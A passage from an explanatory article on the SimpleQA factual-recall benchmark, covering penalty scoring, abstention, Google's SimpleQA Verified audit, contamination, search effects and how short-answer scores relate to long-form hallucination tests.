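| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Points at *p* = 1, no rule stated | Points at *p* = 1, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
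| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

All four models did better under a penalty when told about it, and Grok 4 improved the most. But when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of three and nine points, all four still scored below zero. Each would have done better by declining every question, as would the models of 2024.

The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations: having a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. With no rule stated, this lowered the accuracy of all four models (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised every score. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped with no penalty, but for that run they changed the method to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the improvement doesn't show whether abstaining helps.

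They acknowledge the drawback that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model could therefore follow stated penalties perfectly on a test and still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation. There is also no grade among the three for a tentative but useful answer, such as "I would guess 1985, but check".

### The case for telling models to guess

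When Kalai and colleagues told the models to guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while Gemini 3 Pro's didn't change. Abstentions make knowledge harder to measure, so comparing the two by ordinary accuracy would have exaggerated the difference in what they know.

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, ran into this problem with SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned set from Haas and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, so its accuracy could be at most 18%, however much it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%.

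On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction to every question. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that a wrong answer carries no penalty. Epoch AI chose this wording after trying nine on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew the older scores and now reports accuracy alone, because accuracy is easier to interpret than the F-score that the Google researchers use.

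Like Epoch AI, Kalai and colleagues want a test without penalties for wrong answers to tell the model to guess, so that a cautious model doesn't lose points for following a different rule. But they would also run the test again with penalties, which Epoch AI doesn't do. Epoch AI's new scores are better evidence of what a model can recall, but they no longer show whether it would admit ignorance to someone who asked the question without telling it to guess.

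### A test that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, took the opposite approach in its own test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty score with *p* = 1. Abstentions carry no penalty, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero.

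Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, however well it does on other questions. Kalai and colleagues consider this kind of score arguably better than plain accuracy, but object that 50% isn't the right threshold in every case. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. GPT-4o's rate on SimpleQA was 98%. A model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

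The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, the rate rises to 67%, because the same 20 wrong answers are now divided by the 30 questions it didn't get right instead of 40.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above zero. Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. By about the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

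The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, again did not have the highest accuracy, but it made far fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, so its score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the main score, so its accuracy must have been below 50%.

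Artificial Analysis also counts accuracy and hallucination in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because a model's willingness to abstain now affects its place in a general ranking and not only its result on a separate hallucination test.

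## What have SimpleQA scores shown since 2024, and how far can they be trusted?

Within four months of publishing SimpleQA, OpenAI was using it to promote GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), reports an accuracy of 62.5% for GPT-4.5, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's broader knowledge to the scale of its training. GPT-4.5 outscored o1 even though o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4.5 does not, which fits the original paper's results, in which reasoning did little to make up for missing knowledge.

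GPT-4.5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o but was no better at declining the ones it would get wrong. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% wrongly, and declined only 0.4%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 99% and declined the rest, much like GPT-4o.

The table shows accuracy without search, in per cent, for selected models. In the SimpleQA column, the first two figures come from OpenAI and the other three from tests by Kalai and colleagues. Haas and colleagues tested all the models in the last column except Claude Mythos Preview. The figure for that model comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model.

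| Model | Released | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 62.5 | – |
| o3 | 2025 | – | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | – | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 2025 | – | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | – | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 49 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 71 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | – | 70.2 |

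The strongest models now recall far more facts than those of 2024, when the best score in the original paper was o1-preview's 42.7%. Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-5 scored well below the older GPT-4.5, perhaps because GPT-4.5 was unusually large.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy is low mainly because it declined 64.5% of the questions. Of the answers it gave, 54.1% were right, about the same as GPT-5's 53.8%. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the table whose weights anyone can download, rarely declined and got about a third of the questions right.

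OpenAI now gives the test less prominence. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page for a much newer model, lists dozens of test results but none from SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified. The page includes a fabrication test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor 12.2% (lower is better), but that test measures false claims about the model's own abilities rather than about the world. Epoch AI's scores can't be added directly to the table either, because its newer prompt instructs models to guess.

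Other researchers have adapted the format for Chinese and Korean.

### What Google's audit removed

Haas and colleagues found that many of SimpleQA's questions were near-copies of one another. For example, 119 were about when a Colombian municipality was founded. Smaller clusters covered the codes of Indian vehicle registration offices and which episode of *South Park* a particular event happens in. Haas and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's incentives encouraged the trainers to write questions in batches. A model could gain up to 2.8 percentage points from the Colombian questions alone, which is more than the gap between some leading models.

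Dates made up 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA, so a model that was weak on dates could get a score that understated its general knowledge. In SimpleQA Verified, dates make up 22%.

The researchers cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in stages:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Wording or meaning very close to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
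| Source website restricts AI companies' use of its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions on the topic or with that type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguity or conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 questions removed from SimpleQA, about 4%, were cut for ambiguity or conflicting sources, so the size of the cut doesn't show that three quarters of the benchmark was wrong.

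But the researchers looked for conflicting sources only among the 1,218 remaining questions, and 145 out of 1,218 is 12%, about four times OpenAI's 3% estimate for the full set. The share in the full set is probably lower than 12%. When choosing which of several similar questions to keep, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Questions with wrong reference answers are especially likely to be among these, because the grader marks correct responses to them as incorrect. Still, even if none of the 3,108 questions removed earlier was faulty, 145 would be 3.4% of the original set. OpenAI's estimate therefore looks too low, though perhaps not by much.

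Haas and colleagues also audited the grader. They had it mark a set of responses ten times each, at a setting that makes its output vary, and read the responses on which its marks disagreed most. It was inconsistent when a response added extra information, gave an approximate number, said the information did not exist, or avoided the question without quite declining to answer. For example, one question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

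The researchers therefore added an acceptable range to the reference answers for many numerical questions. For example, the reference answer for the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, so the original grader marked 8,333 wrong. The new range is 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still match exactly. The researchers also changed the grading rules so that a response listing several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

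### How much the audit changed the scores

Some stages of the audit raised scores, while others lowered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 54.0 on the 1,218 questions left after the first four stages in the table. Its score rose to 56.5 when Haas and colleagues removed the ambiguous and conflicting questions, and to 58.4 when they accepted a range of numbers. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original SimpleQA.

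The average F-score also changed little across the 13 models that the researchers tested on both sets with the same grader, falling by only 0.3 points. The researchers deliberately made the test harder again after cleaning it, so the small drop doesn't mean that the faults were harmless.

Some models' scores changed more than the average suggests. GPT-4o's F-score fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4, while o4-mini's rose by 2.9. The selection of hard questions probably explains the three falls. GPT-4o was one of the models whose mistakes determined which questions stayed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the two Claude models, was another. OpenAI risked the same kind of bias when it filtered the original questions with its own models.

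Google had an interest in the result, since its Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new test. But the audit doesn't seem to have created that lead, because Gemini also came first on the old test. It led GPT-5 by 4.6 points on the old test and 3.3 on the new one.

Scores on the smaller set are less precise. For a model that gets about half the questions right, chance alone can move a score on 1,000 questions by about three points in either direction, compared with about 1.5 points on 4,326. GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over o3 on SimpleQA Verified is therefore too small to be evidence that GPT-5 knows more.

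### Why scores with search belong in a separate ranking

Without web search, GPT-4o answers 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% for a version with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. With search, GPT-4o only had to find a page like the ones the trainers had used, so its higher score doesn't mean it had learned thousands more obscure facts.

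The test also barely distinguishes good models from better ones when they can use search. If around 3% of the questions are faulty, a score of 95% is already close to the highest a model could get by answering correctly. Haas and colleagues likewise report near-perfect results with tools on SimpleQA Verified and recommend the test only for measuring recall.

Public rankings don't always separate scores achieved with search from scores achieved from memory. LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, ranks 44 models on SimpleQA using scores their developers reported. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp comes first with 97.1%, while the average is 37.8%. The ranking's summary doesn't mention search, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp almost certainly had it, since the best scores from memory are around 70%. Its rank therefore doesn't show whether it can answer more questions from memory than the models below it.

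### Have models already seen the answers?

SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since October 2024, so developers of later models could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. Such training, called contamination, raises a model's score without improving its recall of other facts.

Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on data from SimpleQA Verified. For the leading models in general, the scores in the table above are some evidence against wholesale memorisation. A model that had memorised every answer would score close to 100% without search, and none of them scores much above 70%.

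The audit also suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not memorised the whole answer key. A model that had done so would score as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, because it would repeat the recorded answers whether or not they were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores before and after the 145 faulty questions were removed imply that it matched the reference answer on only about a third of them, compared with 56% of the rest. This estimate is rough because the researchers also corrected some answers at the same stage. Neither argument rules out that a model has memorised part of the test.

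A stronger safeguard is to keep some questions secret. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with its FACTS Benchmark Suite, a set of four tests of factual accuracy, one of which tests recall from memory. It published 3,513 examples and had Kaggle, a platform that hosts data-science competitions, keep others private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones. But the suite's headline score averages the results from both sets, so it would not show such a gap.

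A model with search can also find a copy of the test while taking it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI checked the search logs of three agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, for copies of test questions hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The agents retrieved copies for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but for only 43 to 52 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, or about 1%.

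Two of the three agents got all of those SimpleQA questions right, about seven percentage points better than they did on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if copying explains all of it, copying added about four correct answers to each agent's total, or less than 0.1 percentage points.

That calculation covers only copies on Hugging Face. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before SimpleQA's release, scores fell. The agents may have been finding leaked answers elsewhere too, or they may have lost useful newer pages unrelated to the test. Either way, leaked answers affect SimpleQA scores with search far less than the model's ability to look things up does.

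### Do good short answers predict accurate long ones?

OpenAI left this question open when it released SimpleQA. HalluHard comes closer to ordinary use, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, each based on the previous response, so a conversation has three responses. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims.

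In the first three subjects, an automatic judge takes up to five claims from each response and looks up the cited sources. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change. For programming, the judge counts a whole response as a hallucination if it uses software packages or functions that don't exist.

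Three of the models that Fan and colleagues tested also appear in the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues. All figures are percentages, measured without search. The SimpleQA error rates are calculated from the published accuracies and penalty scores.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA error rate | HalluHard hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning on HalluHard) | 49 | 44 | 64.8 |
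| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 60.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had almost twice the SimpleQA accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, but their hallucination rates on HalluHard were nearly the same. SimpleQA error rates matched the HalluHard results more closely, with those two models close together and GPT-5 worse than both. This makes sense because abstaining lowers accuracy on SimpleQA but doesn't produce a false claim in either test. With only three models, however, the pattern could be a coincidence.

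Within the GPT-5 family, models that scored higher on SimpleQA Verified also hallucinated less on HalluHard. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 answered 10%, 17% and 51% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, and their hallucination rates on HalluHard were 85%, 76% and 72%. GPT-5 answered five times as many questions correctly as GPT-5 nano, but its hallucination rate was only about a sixth lower.

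HalluHard's rates are so high partly because it has a stricter standard than SimpleQA and counts a true statement with a bad citation as a hallucination. Its judge is also less reliable than SimpleQA's grader. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers 97% of the time on whether a source existed, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

Search helped much less than it does on SimpleQA. It halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate to 30% and reduced that of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, from 54% to 38%. On questions about research papers, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 39% to 7%, but the sources it cited still didn't support about 30% of its claims. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Answering a SimpleQA question with search is mostly a matter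 of finding a source, whereas a detailed response also depends on reading the source properly.

One-line questions also can't test whether models hallucinate more as a conversation goes on. In the subjects that required citations, models hallucinated more in later responses, and they repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first response. In programming, they hallucinated less in later responses, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

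Another approach is to train a model to be more factual and see whether its short and long answers improve together. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied five such training methods to Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each version on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and had it write almost 500 biographies. An automatic checker compared the claims in the biographies with web search results. The table shows results for the original model and three of the five methods.

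| Training method | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA declined | Biography claims supported | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 81.2% | 35.1% | 27.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 28.1% | 29.8 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 25.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 37.4% | 0.6 |

KnowRL barely changed the SimpleQA results but made the biographies clearly less accurate, so a developer who tested only short answers would have missed the decline. FAITH's apparent improvement on both tests came from the model no longer declining questions and shortening its biographies to about a sentence. FactGRPO also got more SimpleQA answers right by declining less often, but the share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 18% to 9%.

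These results are weak evidence about large models. The untrained Llama model got only 34 of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions right, so any relationship would have been hard to detect, and none of the methods improved SimpleQA accuracy significantly.

Amatya and colleagues also found that long responses are hard to score consistently. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. Their main checker also credits true statements that are irrelevant to the request. So a weak match with SimpleQA could partly reflect errors in scoring the long responses.
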